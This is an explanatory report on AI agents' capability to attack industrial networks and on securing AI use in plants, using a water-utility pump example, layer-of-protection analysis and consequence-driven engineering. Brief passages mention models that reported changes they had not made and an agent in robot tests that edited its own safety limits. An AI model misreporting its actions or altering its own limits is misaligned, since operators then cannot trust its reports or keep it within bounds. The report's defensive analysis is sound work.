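The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges. One requires a 32-step attack on a company network, and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system.

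Counting completed steps gives partial credit, so evaluators can see progress before any model completes an attack. The count needs careful interpretation because steps differ in difficulty and a model that gets stuck early never attempts the later ones. A low score on an industrial range could mean that the model does not understand controllers or that it never reached one.

AISI found that performance rose log-linearly with the amount of computing the models used during the attack, with no sign of levelling off. This means that each tenfold increase in computing added roughly the same amount of progress. An attacker can therefore get further by spending more on computing, and a score is hard to interpret without knowing how much computing was used.

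An AI agent's score for attacking a company network matters to industrial plants because intruders often get in through the office network, but the score does not measure the agent's ability to attack industrial equipment.

### Why the tests measure different things

*CyScenarioBench*, a set of tests from the AI security company Irregular, distinguishes three levels of difficulty. A task tests one skill, such as writing code. A path tests a sequence of steps, which requires planning and decisions. A campaign is a full simulated attack with obstacles and several possible routes. A model can do well on every task and still fail a campaign because it loses track of earlier findings or keeps trying a route that is closed.

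The tests also differ in what responds to the model.

| Kind of test | What responds to the model | What it measures well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning on paper (Frenos) | Nothing, or only the evaluator | Knowledge and ordering of steps, over thousands of attempts | Whether the plan would work, and whether the model could repair it |
| Simulated network (AISI) | Software that imitates a network | Persistence and adaptation, with repeatable scores | Quirks of real equipment that the designers left out |
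| Real equipment (Booz Allen) | Actual controllers and machines | Whether commands work and what the devices refuse | Reliable success rates, if there are only a few runs |

A good score on a written planning test may therefore overstate what a model can do, because a sensible plan can still fail when a controller rejects one command, as happened in Booz Allen's laboratory. Written tests can also understate a model's ability. Booz Allen's models recovered from dead ends by looking at what had gone wrong and changing their approach, which a model asked only for a written plan has no chance to do.

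Simulations let engineers repeat the same attack after every change to the defences. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports that this took far less time than it otherwise would have. A utility could use the same method to check whether a second gateway or a stricter firewall blocks an attack, without putting its own pumps at risk.

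Tests on real equipment are still necessary for the last links of the chain, despite accidents like the one that destroyed Forescout's controller. A simulator blocks a remote motor start only if its designers included the local setting, and a plant's staff need to know whether the setting on their own motor works.

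## Government guidance on AI in industrial plants

Booz Allen's models entered a plant network as intruders, but a plant's owner may also want to use one there, for example to forecast demand or plan maintenance. The main official advice on doing this is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA wrote with Australia's cyber security centre and seven other agencies.

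Suppose a town's water utility pumps water up to a tower, from which it flows down to homes. Electricity is cheaper at night, so the utility wants an AI model to advise it when to run the pumps. The agencies' four principles would apply roughly as follows.

| Principle | What the utility would do |
|---|---|
| Understand AI | Learn how the model can fail, and train operators to check its advice against gauges and other sensors |
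| Consider AI use in the OT domain | Decide whether the job needs AI, which data the supplier may hold, and what the contract must cover |
| Establish AI governance and assurance frameworks | Name the people responsible, test the model away from the live pumps, and include it in security audits |
| Embed oversight and failsafe practices | Keep people involved in decisions, log the model's advice, and keep a way to run the plant without it |

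The agencies advise owners to check whether an established technology already meets the need. Ordinary optimisation software may be enough here, since it can plan pumping from electricity prices, the size of the tower and past demand. A language model might improve the schedule by reading notices about events such as a street festival or a burst main, but the utility should ask for evidence that it does. In the agencies' example, an owner considering AI to predict generator failures sets targets in advance, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. The utility could similarly set a target for electricity savings and require that the water in the tower never fall below its reserve level.

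The agencies also conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants. A model could therefore suggest when to pump but should not decide whether to ignore a pressure alarm.

### What leaves the plant

To plan the pumping, the model needs recent tower levels, flow rates and the state of each pump. CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the plant sends this data out and the AI system has no standing connection into the plant. They recommend one-way transfer through a buffer that keeps an audit record. Language models would typically work in the office layers of the Purdue model, using data exported from the plant.

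The agencies give special protection to engineering data such as network diagrams, equipment lists and controller logic because it stays useful to an attacker for years. A pressure reading loses most of its value sooner, but a model trained on many readings may retain patterns from them.

This creates a problem because Joo and Kim's models interpreted an air-handling plant much better when they had a written description of it. The utility could give the model the tower and pump capacities needed for its calculations and withhold the unneeded network diagrams and controller programs.

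The contract should state where the supplier stores the data and whether the supplier may train models on it. The agencies also advise owners to ask whether the product can run on site without a constant internet connection, and to keep the right to switch AI features off. The supplier should tell its customers if it discovers that the model can give improper advice. A large electricity company may be able to negotiate these terms, but a small town may have to accept the supplier's standard contract or go without the product.

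### One-way gateways

A one-way gateway, or data diode, typically connects two networks through an optical fibre with a transmitter at the plant end and only a receiver at the office end. An expert quoted in Industrial Cyber's *Adapting NIST SP 800-82r3 to tackle complexity of cyber threats* says the third revision of NIST's operational technology guide names these devices.

Most network programs expect a reply confirming that each message arrived. No reply can come back through the gateway, so software at the plant end sends the data without confirmation, often with extra information for correcting errors. Software at the office end uses the data to keep a copy of the plant's records, and the model reads that copy.

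The gateway also keeps the model's schedule out. The simplest solution is for an operator to read the schedule on an office screen and type it into the plant's SCADA software. For a few pumps this might take five minutes a day, and it gives the operator a chance to notice a strange value. If the schedule changed every few minutes, typing would be impractical, and the utility would need a separate, carefully guarded inward connection that accepts only a schedule in a fixed format.

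A one-way gateway does not protect the data that leaves through it. It also does not block access through a modem that a contractor has attached to a pumping station.

### Zones and guarded crossings

IEC 62443, the main international series of standards for securing industrial control systems, divides a plant into zones and conduits. A zone is a group of equipment with the same security needs, and a conduit is a controlled connection between zones, such as the one through the gateway. The owner assesses what could go wrong in each zone and sets its protection accordingly.

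The Purdue model, by contrast, sorts equipment by function. The Swedish newsletter OT-Säkerhet (2026) stresses that the model is not a security architecture. Two pumps at the same Purdue level may belong in different zones if one fills a reserve tank and the other supplies a hospital.

For the pump schedule, the zones might look like this.

| Zone | What sits there | What may enter |
|---|---|---|
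| Safety | Pump cut-outs and protection against excess pressure | No commands from other zones |
| Pump control | Controllers, level switches and fixed limits | An approved schedule from the operations zone |
| Operations | SCADA software and plant records | A schedule that an operator types in |
| Buffer | A copy of selected readings | Readings through the one-way gateway |
| Office and cloud | The AI model | Readings from the buffer |

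The attack on Petro Rabigh showed that the safety zone must be unreachable from every other zone, so the utility's cut-outs should have their own sensors and wiring.

IEC 62443 also defines four security levels according to the attacker that a zone should withstand. Level 1 covers accidental or casual misuse. Level 2 covers deliberate attacks by people with general skills and few resources, level 3 adds industrial knowledge and moderate resources, and level 4 assumes extensive resources and strong motivation. AI makes these categories less reliable because someone with general skills can now get some industrial knowledge from a model. An owner who chose level 2 because few local criminals understood controllers should reconsider that choice.

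### Who approves a change

CISA and its partners advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person involved. Where a model only gives advice, they suggest putting its recommendations through the plant's existing process for approving changes. At the utility, the operator on duty could approve the daily schedule, while a change to the tower's minimum level would also need an engineer's approval.

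The agencies want the log to record the model under its own identity, separate from any person or ordinary program. Investigators could then tell whether the model made a bad recommendation or an operator made a typing error. Such questions were much harder to answer at the smaller Polish heat plant because logs were missing.

The agencies also suggest asking the model to explain its advice, though they acknowledge it is an open question whether current explanation tools are adequate for plants. Joo and Kim's models reported changes they had not made, so a fluent explanation is weak evidence that a schedule is sound. The operator would learn more from a graph of the expected tower level, which ordinary software can calculate from the schedule.

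A person cannot supervise everything at machine speed. The agencies warn that when AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before operators know about it. They recommend using safety thresholds and independent sensor readings to pause the process and bring in a person.

### Fixed limits between model and pump

Bounded actuation means putting a fixed program between the model and the equipment that accepts only permitted actions, like the setpoint limits in *ThermoLLM*.

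Suppose the tower holds 2,000 cubic metres and the utility wants to keep at least 800 for fires and breakdowns. If the town uses 100 cubic metres an hour, a full tower can supply it for 12 hours before reaching the reserve. The model proposes keeping the pumps off from six in the morning until ten at night to avoid expensive electricity. Over those 16 hours the town would use 1,600 cubic metres, leaving only 400. The program calculates this and rejects the schedule.

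A limit of 12 hours without pumping would also catch this error, but it would fail on a hot day. If demand rose to 150 cubic metres an hour, the tower would reach its reserve after eight hours. A better rule starts a pump whenever the level falls to 800, regardless of the schedule. That rule depends on the level sensor, so a separate float switch should trigger the pump if the sensor sticks or someone falsifies its reading.

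The program also needs limits on how often a pump may start, because frequent starts can overheat a motor even when the tower level is normal. Within all these limits, a hijacked model could still lose the utility money by running the pumps when electricity is most expensive, but the town would still have water.

#### An experiment with connected devices

*Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems* (Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to gateways that connect small devices, such as sensors, to a network. When a gateway comes under attack, the paper's system, ASPO, chooses from ten defences, such as dividing the network or blocking listed senders.

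Language models first propose combinations of these measures. A fixed program then makes the final choice. In simplified form, the two steps are:

C = f(S, P)

Y = g(C, b, M, B)

Here S describes the situation, P is the list of ten measures, and C is the set of combinations that the models propose. The program g selects the final combination Y based on the gateway's spare resources b, a table M of conflicting measures, and the maximum number B that may run together. An attacker who sends misleading traffic can distort S and so influence C, but cannot make the program activate a measure outside the list. If a choice fails the final checks, ASPO returns to a safe basic set-up.

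In tests of 500 and 1,000 decisions on gateways with recorded attack traffic, ASPO never activated conflicting measures and stayed within its resource limits. When the models explored more options, delays in the slowest cases fell by 21.9% and energy overhead in the most demanding cases fell by 23.1%.

The perfect score on conflicts shows only that the program worked as designed, because it exists to reject every conflicting combination. ASPO could still choose a permitted but useless defence if it had a distorted picture of the attack. Jamshidi and colleagues also assume that nobody has tampered with the program, its list or the hardware. That assumption would be unsafe if the model could edit its own limits, as an agent did in Sun and Zhang's robot tests.

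ASPO switches security measures on and off, so the experiment does not show how well such a program would protect a pump. Joo and Kim's trial on a working air-handling plant is a closer match. Physical limits are also harder to write than a table of conflicts, because how long pumping can safely stop depends on the weather, the time of day and how much water people use.

### When the model fails

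CISA and its partners recommend that every process that uses AI be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation. They also advise owners to decide in advance how badly the model must perform to trigger the switch.

The utility's conventional automation can be as simple as two switches in the tower, one that starts the pumps when the water is low and another that stops them when it is high. This setup uses more expensive daytime electricity, but it needs no forecast or internet connection.

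If the supplier's service goes down, no new schedule arrives. Each schedule should therefore expire after a day, so that the pumps do not keep following an old one. If the model produces an impossible schedule, the fixed program rejects it and the switches take over.

A gradual decline in a model's accuracy is harder to notice. If a new housing estate raises demand, a model trained on earlier years may keep underestimating how much water the town needs. The agencies call this model drift and advise owners to track performance over time. The utility could compare the predicted tower level with the real one each morning and stop using the model if the gap stays too large for several days.

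The agencies warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment without it. The utility could switch the model off for one day a month to check that the switches work and the operators remember what to do. This would be worth the modest increase in the electricity bill.

### NIST's new draft

NIST is revising its 2023 guide to OT security, by Stouffer and colleagues. In January, NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposed new or expanded guidance on several technologies, including AI and machine learning. NIST released the draft fourth revision on 21 September and accepted comments until 30 November.

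NIST's draft revision of the guide by Stouffer and colleagues covers more kinds of plant, including water systems, food and agriculture, freight rail and ships, and has more on equipment connected to the cloud. NIST has also reorganised the guide around its general Cybersecurity Framework and expanded the advice on keeping track of equipment and monitoring networks. AI is not on NIST's list of the main changes.

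The new advice on security architecture may be the change that matters most for AI agents. It focuses on protecting management functions, including the tools for reprogramming or reconfiguring equipment, and on applying zero trust. Zero trust means checking each access request without assuming that anything already inside the network is safe. Under zero trust, the shared gateway in Booz Allen's laboratory would have needed fresh permission for each sensitive command.

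### Voluntary advice and binding law

CISA and its partners state that following the December 2025 principles is voluntary. A water utility can therefore ignore them without breaking any rule, although its customers would bear much of the harm if the water stopped. The advice can still help plant owners write contracts and question suppliers, but it works best for organisations that already take security seriously.

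The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, makes some comparable requirements compulsory for manufacturers of machines such as pumps and robots.

- Connecting another device to the machine must not create a dangerous situation.
- The manufacturer must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental and deliberate corruption.
- Where the risks call for it, control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard.
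- An independent body must assess safety components that use machine learning and change their own behaviour.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital parts, including many controllers and motor drives. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited weaknesses and severe security incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most other duties apply from 11 December 2027, when manufacturers will have to sell products without known exploitable weaknesses, set them up securely by default and provide security updates. The update period must reflect how long people are expected to use the product, and is normally at least five years.

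These laws especially help small buyers, because a town gets the same protection as a large company without having to negotiate for it. Their effect will be slow, because the design requirements generally cover products that reach the market after the application dates. A controller that a European utility bought in 2025 could therefore run until 2040 without meeting them. The laws also leave much to the owner, who can still connect a well-designed controller carelessly. A separate cloud service that only advises on pumping may fall outside both laws.

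Some governments are also considering rules for the plants themselves. OT-Säkerhet describes a trend in seven countries, including Australia, the United States and Norway, towards expecting vital production to continue without outside systems, in one example for three months. A plant could still use a pump schedule from a cloud model under such a rule if the tower switches could take over, but it would not comply if the pumps had to wait for the model's instructions.

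### Small utilities

Many utilities would struggle to follow the advice. WaterWorld's *What recent cyberattacks reveal about securing water utility OT* reports that smaller utilities often have no dedicated security expert and depend on outside firms. Under the four principles, AI specialists, security staff, plant engineers and senior managers should work together, but in a small town one person may both run the waterworks and repair the roads.

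The model may also cost more than it saves. If a town spends $50,000 a year on electricity for pumping and the model saves 10%, that leaves $5,000 a year to pay for the model, the gateway, the testing and the staff time. A town that cannot afford the safeguards can instead use a timer to run the pumps at night, with the tower switches as a backup.

Staying away from AI does not protect the town from attackers who use it, so it still needs basic security. Several organisations offer free help:

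- NIST's *Cybersecurity for the Water and Wastewater Sector* (2026) demonstrates secure ways to provide remote access to plant equipment.
- NIST has also produced a one-page guide to immediate steps for building operators with few resources, and recommends it to water utilities too.
- The Water Environment Federation directs utilities to the EPA's technical assistance programme and to risk guidance for small systems from the American Water Works Association.

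Direct assistance would probably help a small utility more than another guidance document, because someone still has to find the modem, change the password and test the pump. AI could do some of the work, such as simulating attacks, as Pacific Northwest National Laboratory did with Claude, but the utility would need someone to build the simulation and act on the results.

The OT Cyber Coalition, an American industry group, published *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* on 17 November 2026. The report draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration. These include better funding for operators with few resources and stronger requirements for manufacturers to build security in, according to The IT Nerd (2026). The coalition's members include companies that sell industrial security products and would benefit from such spending.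 The July attacks show why better security is needed, but the recommendations do not themselves fund equipment such as gateways.

The coalition also cites a SANS Institute survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. A plant can lose every outside connection and still run automatically if its own controllers work, so the other 85% would not necessarily fail after two days without the internet. Local automation is especially valuable to a small utility, which may have too few people to operate pumps by hand for long.

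### Updates that interrupt service

A utility cannot cut off a town's water every time a manufacturer issues a security update.

The tower offers a way round this because, when full, it holds 12 hours of ordinary demand above the example utility's reserve. Staff could update the pump controller in the morning, test it, and restore the old program or fit a spare if something went wrong. Updates are safer at a station with two pumps on separate controllers, because one pump can run while staff update the other's controller. The utility should still avoid updating during a heatwave or on a day when firefighters are likely to need a lot of water.

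Some equipment cannot be updated because its manufacturer has stopped issuing updates or gone out of business. The OT Cyber Coalition wants specific protections for such systems. Taking them off the internet remains the simplest protection.

The AI model will need updates too, and a supplier may replace it with a newer version that plans differently. Updates are easier to manage if the model is kept outside the plant, because the utility can test the new version on last month's readings while the tower switches control the pumps and keep the town supplied with water.

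## How much protection layers add

Every safeguard costs money or makes the system less convenient to use, so an owner who already has a guarded gateway and a pump cut-out will ask how much a third layer would add. Chemical engineers answer such questions with layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which estimates how often an accident will get past all of a plant's safeguards. They developed it for failures such as stuck valves and operator mistakes. Attackers behave differently, and accounting for this changes which layers are worth adding.

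### Multiplying the layers

LOPA grew out of a conference on chemical safety in 1997 and a handbook published in 2001, according to AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. The analyst takes one cause and one accident at a time, and estimates how often the cause occurs and how often each layer fails when the plant needs it. An accident requires every layer to fail, so the probabilities multiply:

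harmful events per year = initiating events per year × p₁ × p₂ × p₃

Each p is the probability that one layer fails. Suppose an intruder makes one serious attempt a year to overheat a vessel, and three layers protect it: a login at the gateway, a temperature limit in the controller's program, and a separate cut-out on the heater. If each layer fails one time in ten, the expected rate is 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 harmful events a year, or one every thousand years on average.

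AIChE's *LOPA* describes the method's inputs as order-of-magnitude estimates. A safeguard counts as a layer only if it prevents the accident when it works and is independent of the initiating event and the other layers. An alarm that sounds after a vessel has burst doesn't count, because it can't prevent the burst. Two passwords stored in the same file count as one layer, because anyone who steals the file gets both.

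### When one theft disables two layers

A common-cause failure is a single event that disables several layers, such as a flood that ruins both a pump and its backup in the same basement. A stolen credential can have the same effect. An engineer's password might open the gateway and also allow changes to the controller's program, which would leave only the cut-out still working.

If this happens in one attempt in twenty, the yearly rate becomes:

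0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.00595

That is about 0.006 harmful events a year, or roughly one every 170 years, which is six times worse. The stolen credential accounts for 84% of the total even though it matters in only 5% of attempts, which affects what the owner should buy.

| Change | Harmful events per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0060 |
| Add a fourth layer that the same credential also disables | 0.0051 |
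| Halve the chance of a stolen credential | 0.0035 |
| Use separate credentials, so that one theft cannot disable two layers | 0.0010 |
| Add a fourth layer that no credential can disable | 0.0006 |

Each added layer in the table fails one time in ten. A new layer that shares an existing weakness reduces the risk by only 14%, while separate credentials might cost almost nothing. The gateway that could command fourteen devices in Booz Allen's laboratory is the same kind of shared weakness.

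In *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis*, Frempong-Kore, Sahay and colleagues (2026) studied the controls of a dam's spillway gate. They first applied two standard safety methods to accidental faults and identified 18 ways in which five quantities could go wrong. When they repeated the analysis with an attacker as the cause, they found that barriers that had looked separate shared network equipment that one attacker could compromise. An attacker could also combine several faults that safety engineers normally treat as unrelated, and the usual safeguards might not detect the combination.

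#### A reactor with a connected safety system

*Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) quantifies the effect for a simulated chemical reactor with real industrial controls. An overflow could kill two or more people, so the paper sets a target of at most one overflow in a million years. The ordinary controls and the safety system had separate sensors, valves and processors, but exchanged readings over the network.

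Under standard layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which leaves out attacks on the safety system, that system could fail at most once in 113 demands and still meet the risk target. Tantawy and colleagues then assumed that an attacker had a 0.3% chance of disabling the safety system directly and a 4.3% chance of doing so after taking over the ordinary controls. To meet the same target, the safety equipment could fail only about once in 500 demands.

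Under the formula, if the chance of a successful direct attack exceeds about 0.7%, attacks alone would cause too many overflows to meet the target, however reliable the equipment is. The owner would then have to improve security or remove the network link, because a better valve would not be enough.

The attack probabilities are the weak part of the calculation. Tantawy and colleagues based theirs on their own attempts to break into the equipment and on a public database of software flaws, and they acknowledge that researchers have no agreed figures. Small errors also matter, because raising the chance of a direct attack by a tenth of a percentage point changed the required reliability by about 15% in the safer part of the range and by about 80% near the limit. Such figures are useful for comparing two designs but are too uncertain to quote as forecasts.

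Estimates can be wrong even without an attacker. HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* recounts that after the Buncefield fuel depot in England exploded in 2005, investigators called for safety equipment to be assessed systematically, using commonly agreed methods. Later checks of LOPA studies for similar depots still found recurring problems.

### An attacker who tries again

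Engineers can measure how often relief valves stick because these failures are not deliberate. A failure rate from maintenance records is little help in predicting how a protection layer will perform against an attacker, who looks for the weakest layer, learns from failure and tries again.

Repeated attempts alone make a successful attack more likely. If each attempt independently has a 0.001 chance of success, an attacker who tries once a day has a 31% chance of succeeding at least once in a year (1 − 0.999³⁶⁵).

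Keeping the access they have already gained helps attackers far more. If each of the three layers takes ten attempts on average to get past, an attacker would need an average of 1,000 attempts if all three had to fail at the same moment, as with random faults. But an intruder who gets past the login can stay there and work on the controller, so getting past all three layers takes only 30 attempts on average.

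Detection can restore much of the lost protection by limiting how many times an intruder can try. Suppose defenders notice a fraction d of failed attempts and remove the intruder each time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that the intruder gets past a layer before defenders remove them is p / (p + (1 − p)d). The table uses p = 0.1 and assumes the intruder has unlimited time.

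| Failed attempts that end the intrusion | Chance of passing one layer | Chance of passing all three |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 0.1% |
| Half | 18% | 0.6% |
| One in five | 36% | 4.6% |
| One in ten | 53% | 14.6% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

The original one-in-a-thousand figure is therefore correct only if every failed attempt ends the intrusion. A company that never reads its logs is close to the bottom row, no matter how many layers it has.

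This model is too pessimistic about layers where repeated attempts do not improve the attacker's chances. "One time in ten" may mean that one plant in ten has a weak password, not that a strong password fails on every tenth try. The login page in Monterrey withstood a large automated attack, and another thousand guesses from the same list would also have failed.

However, an attacker who doesn't care which plant they damage can move on to the next one. If 1,000 plants each have a 0.001 chance of failing, one will fail on average. Attackers did something like this to American water systems in July 2026, when they reached large numbers of exposed controllers. Cheap AI agents make this approach easier because an attacker can run many copies at once. An owner who looks only at their own plant's figures will miss the overall risk.

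### The race between attack and response

An alarm prevents harm only if:

detection time + response time < time the attacker still needs

Townsend reported a 16-minute run by Booz Allen, which gives an idea of how short that time can be. The following timetable, invented for illustration, assumes that an alert appears two minutes after the break-in and that the intruder sends a harmful command at minute 20, four minutes after reaching the control network.

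| Step | Weekday | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Alert appears | Minute 2 | Minute 2 |
| Someone opens it | Minute 10 | Minute 30 |
| That person decides it is real | Minute 20 | Minute 45 |
| The plant's operator hears about it | Minute 25 | Minute 55 |
| The operator cuts the connection | Minute 30 | Minute 60 |

The defenders are ten minutes too late on a weekday and forty minutes too late at night, even though the alarm works and nobody is especially slow. Training might save a few minutes, but changing the equipment can save more.

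- A delay makes the machine hold any unusual remote command for 30 minutes. The command would then take effect at minute 50, which is late enough for the weekday staff but not for the night staff. Operators need a button at the machine to skip the wait in an emergency.
- A rate limit restricts how fast a setting can change. If the vessel becomes dangerous 30 degrees above its normal temperature and the setpoint can rise only one degree every two minutes, the danger begins no earlier than minute 80. Both shifts have time to respond.
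- Automatic isolation cuts the link between office and plant one minute after the alert. The link closes at minute 3, before the intruder reaches the control network.

A rate limit in a program that the intruder can edit would be one more layer that a stolen credential can disable.

Tantawy and colleagues count human intervention as a layer only if staff have enough time to reach the reactor and isolate it by hand. Some analysts give no credit for human action. That seems right for attacks that run at software speed, unless a delay or rate limit gives people time to act.

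Slowing an attack does not help if nobody notices it. In April 2025, according to Frempong-Kore and colleagues, intruders used a weak password to open the floodgates of a dam at Lake Risevatnet in Norway. About 7.2 million litres escaped over four hours before operators detected the intrusion. The attack caused no injuries, largely because the river was far below flood level. A flow meter downstream with its own alarm could have alerted someone much sooner.

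### When the shutdown does the damage

Software that stops a plant whenever it detects an intruder would almost always act before the intruder could cause damage, but it would also stop the plant by mistake. If it checked 10,000 events a day and wrongly flagged one in a million, it would cause between three and four false shutdowns a year. If a real intruder reached the plant once in ten years, there would be about 36 false shutdowns for each justified one.

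Stopping can also be unsafe. A reactor may still need cooling after the feed stops, restarting a large plant is hazardous, and an attacker can trigger the shutdown on purpose.

Owners can match the response to the evidence. For example, they might close the connection to the office when network traffic looks suspicious, but stop the plant only when a physical measurement, such as pressure or temperature, passes a limit.

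Using several sensors makes that measurement more trustworthy. *Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation* (Lampe and Gold, 2025) describes a system that compares three signals and acts when two agree. If each sensor gives a false high reading one time in a hundred, a system with a single sensor would trip wrongly at that rate. With two out of three, the rate falls to about three in ten thousand. This calculation again assumes that the sensors give false readings independently, which is not the case if an intruder controls the network carrying all three signals and falsifies them together.

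### Safeguards without software

Some layers contain no program for an intruder to change. In a simple relief valve, a spring holds a disc against an opening in the vessel. If the disc has an area of ten square centimetres and the spring pushes with 1,000 newtons, the valve opens when the pressure reaches ten bar. It opens at that pressure whatever commands the controller sends and whatever the operator's screen shows.

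A mechanical stop is a piece of metal that keeps a valve or a robot's joint from moving past a certain point. A hard-wired trip is an electrical circuit that cuts the power when a switch detects too much heat, pressure or speed. The malware at Petro Rabigh could rewrite a programmable safety controller, but it could not have altered either of these.

Lampe and Gold distinguish three ways to use physical safeguards. An engineer can replace a digital part, run a physical mechanism beside it so that either can act, or set a physical limit just beyond the digital one. For example, replacing a variable-speed drive that needs configuration software with a plain motor starter removes a target, but uses more electricity than a variable speed would. Lampe and Gold also mention drives with small switches on the casing, which keep the variable speed and require an intruder to be in the room.

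These layers make it possible to calculate the rate of harmful events without guessing an attacker's skill. If the attacker beats every digital layer once a year and the relief valve fails one time in a hundred, the rate is 0.01 harmful events a year. This is worse than the earlier 0.006, but it would stay the same if next year's AI models were twice as good at breaking in. A second physical layer of a different kind, with the same failure rate, would reduce it to 0.0001.

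Physical layers can also fail together from a common cause. Corrosion can jam two valves of the same make, and a maintenance crew can leave both closed off after an inspection. A relief valve also needs somewhere safe to discharge, which is hard to provide if the vessel contains toxic gas.

Disconnecting a machine gives the same protection for as long as it stays disconnected. Frempong-Kore and colleagues describe how an Iranian hacker got into the control system of the Bowman Avenue Dam in New York State in 2013. The hacker could read the water level but not move the gate, because staff had manually disconnected the gate for maintenance.

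### Working back from the worst outcome

In March 2007, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a large diesel generator by electronic attack in a test called Aurora. ITPro Today's *Can Your Generator Be Hacked?* (2007) describes a video of the generator shaking and giving off smoke. CNN, which broke the story that September, withheld some details at the government's request.

In Langner's *Aurora revisited by its original project lead* (2014), Perry Pederson, who directed the government programme behind the test, says the engineers who understood the physics expected the generator to break. The programme wanted evidence that would convince policymakers with no technical training. Pederson recalls that finding the weakness took a team of talented engineers a lot of work. Engineering also provided the remedy, a protective device for rotating machinery that went from an idea to a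 commercial product within months.

Aurora was an early demonstration of the problem that the laboratory later developed consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering (CCE) to address. In *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering*, Oberhaus (2025) traces the laboratory's work on such threats to the late 1990s and reports that CCE began as a $300,000 project in 2016. After years of finding and closing weaknesses, the laboratory's researchers had concluded that nobody could close them all, so they wanted a physical backstop to limit the damage when an attack got through.

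Cyber-informed engineering is the broader idea that engineers should consider attacks when they first design a system, before security staff add passwords and firewalls. Control Global's *Cyber-informed engineering protects proactively* explains that CCE was the first practical form of this idea. In Idaho National Laboratory's *Countering Cyber Sabotage*, CCE starts from the assumption that capable attackers are already inside, with stolen credentials and knowledge of the plant.

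The analysis has four steps, which Idaho National Laboratory illustrates with an electricity company.

1. The company chooses the outcomes it must prevent. Storms already cause short power cuts that it can handle, so it might choose the loss of power to a large share of its customers for more than two days.
2. Engineers identify every system, device and exchange of information on which that outcome depends.
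3. The team plans as an attacker would, working out where someone would have to act and what they would need to know.
4. Engineers remove or break those paths, if possible by changing the physical design so that a digital device can no longer cause the outcome.

A water utility might start the analysis by asking what could leave customers without water for a week. Several burnt-out motors might do so if replacements took months to arrive, whereas staff could simply restart a stopped pump. The utility could then concentrate on fitting each motor with a thermal cut-out and keeping a spare motor in stock, and worry less about the dozens of computers that cannot damage a motor.

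The laboratory did this with a large natural gas company to find out how an attacker could reduce the gas supply enough to affect power stations. Oberhaus reports that the team started with thousands of miles of pipeline and narrowed the threat to a handful of compressor stations and digital devices. The first trial, with the electricity company Florida Power and Light, changed how the company ran its digital systems. Both accounts come from the laboratory that developed the method and contain no figures for how much the risk fell.

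Assuming that attackers will break in is useful for design, but they do not always succeed. The laboratory's early paper states that no method of separating systems can be maintained against a modern attacker. That may be true when the attacker is a patient government agency, but a password was enough protection in Monterrey. Passwords are still worth using because they keep out less skilled attackers, even if experts can get past them.

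### Costs and limits

Idaho National Laboratory's *CCE Phase 1* describes the CCE process as "a considerable undertaking". The laboratory has received more than $40 million in federal funding for the method since 2018 and carried out more than 35 training and security engagements, according to Oberhaus. That is around $1 million per engagement, although the money also paid for developing the method. The full version is for organisations whose services are highly critical to national security, according to the laboratory's *Tier 1 Engagement Expectations* (2021). A town with two water operators would have to use a smaller version, consisting of one afternoon with an engineer and a short list of events that must never happen.

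Physical safeguards are also hard to copy from one plant to another. Lampe and Gold name this as the main difficulty with them, because engineers often design them for one particular situation. A company can install a security update on a thousand computers overnight, but it has to size each relief valve for its own vessel, stop the process to fit it, and inspect it for decades. A fixed stop can also get in the way when the plant changes its product or needs more output.

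Planning that starts with the worst outcome can leave smaller ones unaddressed. Most of the American utilities attacked in July 2026 suffered lockouts and short interruptions, which would not have topped a list of worst outcomes, so owners need basic security as well as a disaster plan.

Finally, a physical stop works only when the harm involves crossing a physical limit. The circuit breakers in Ukraine opened as designed. A relief valve cannot detect that a medicine factory has mixed the wrong dose at the right pressure, or that someone has altered safety test records. An intruder could keep a water plant's disinfectant slightly too low for weeks without straining a pipe or overheating a motor, and the utility would find out only if someone tested the water independently.
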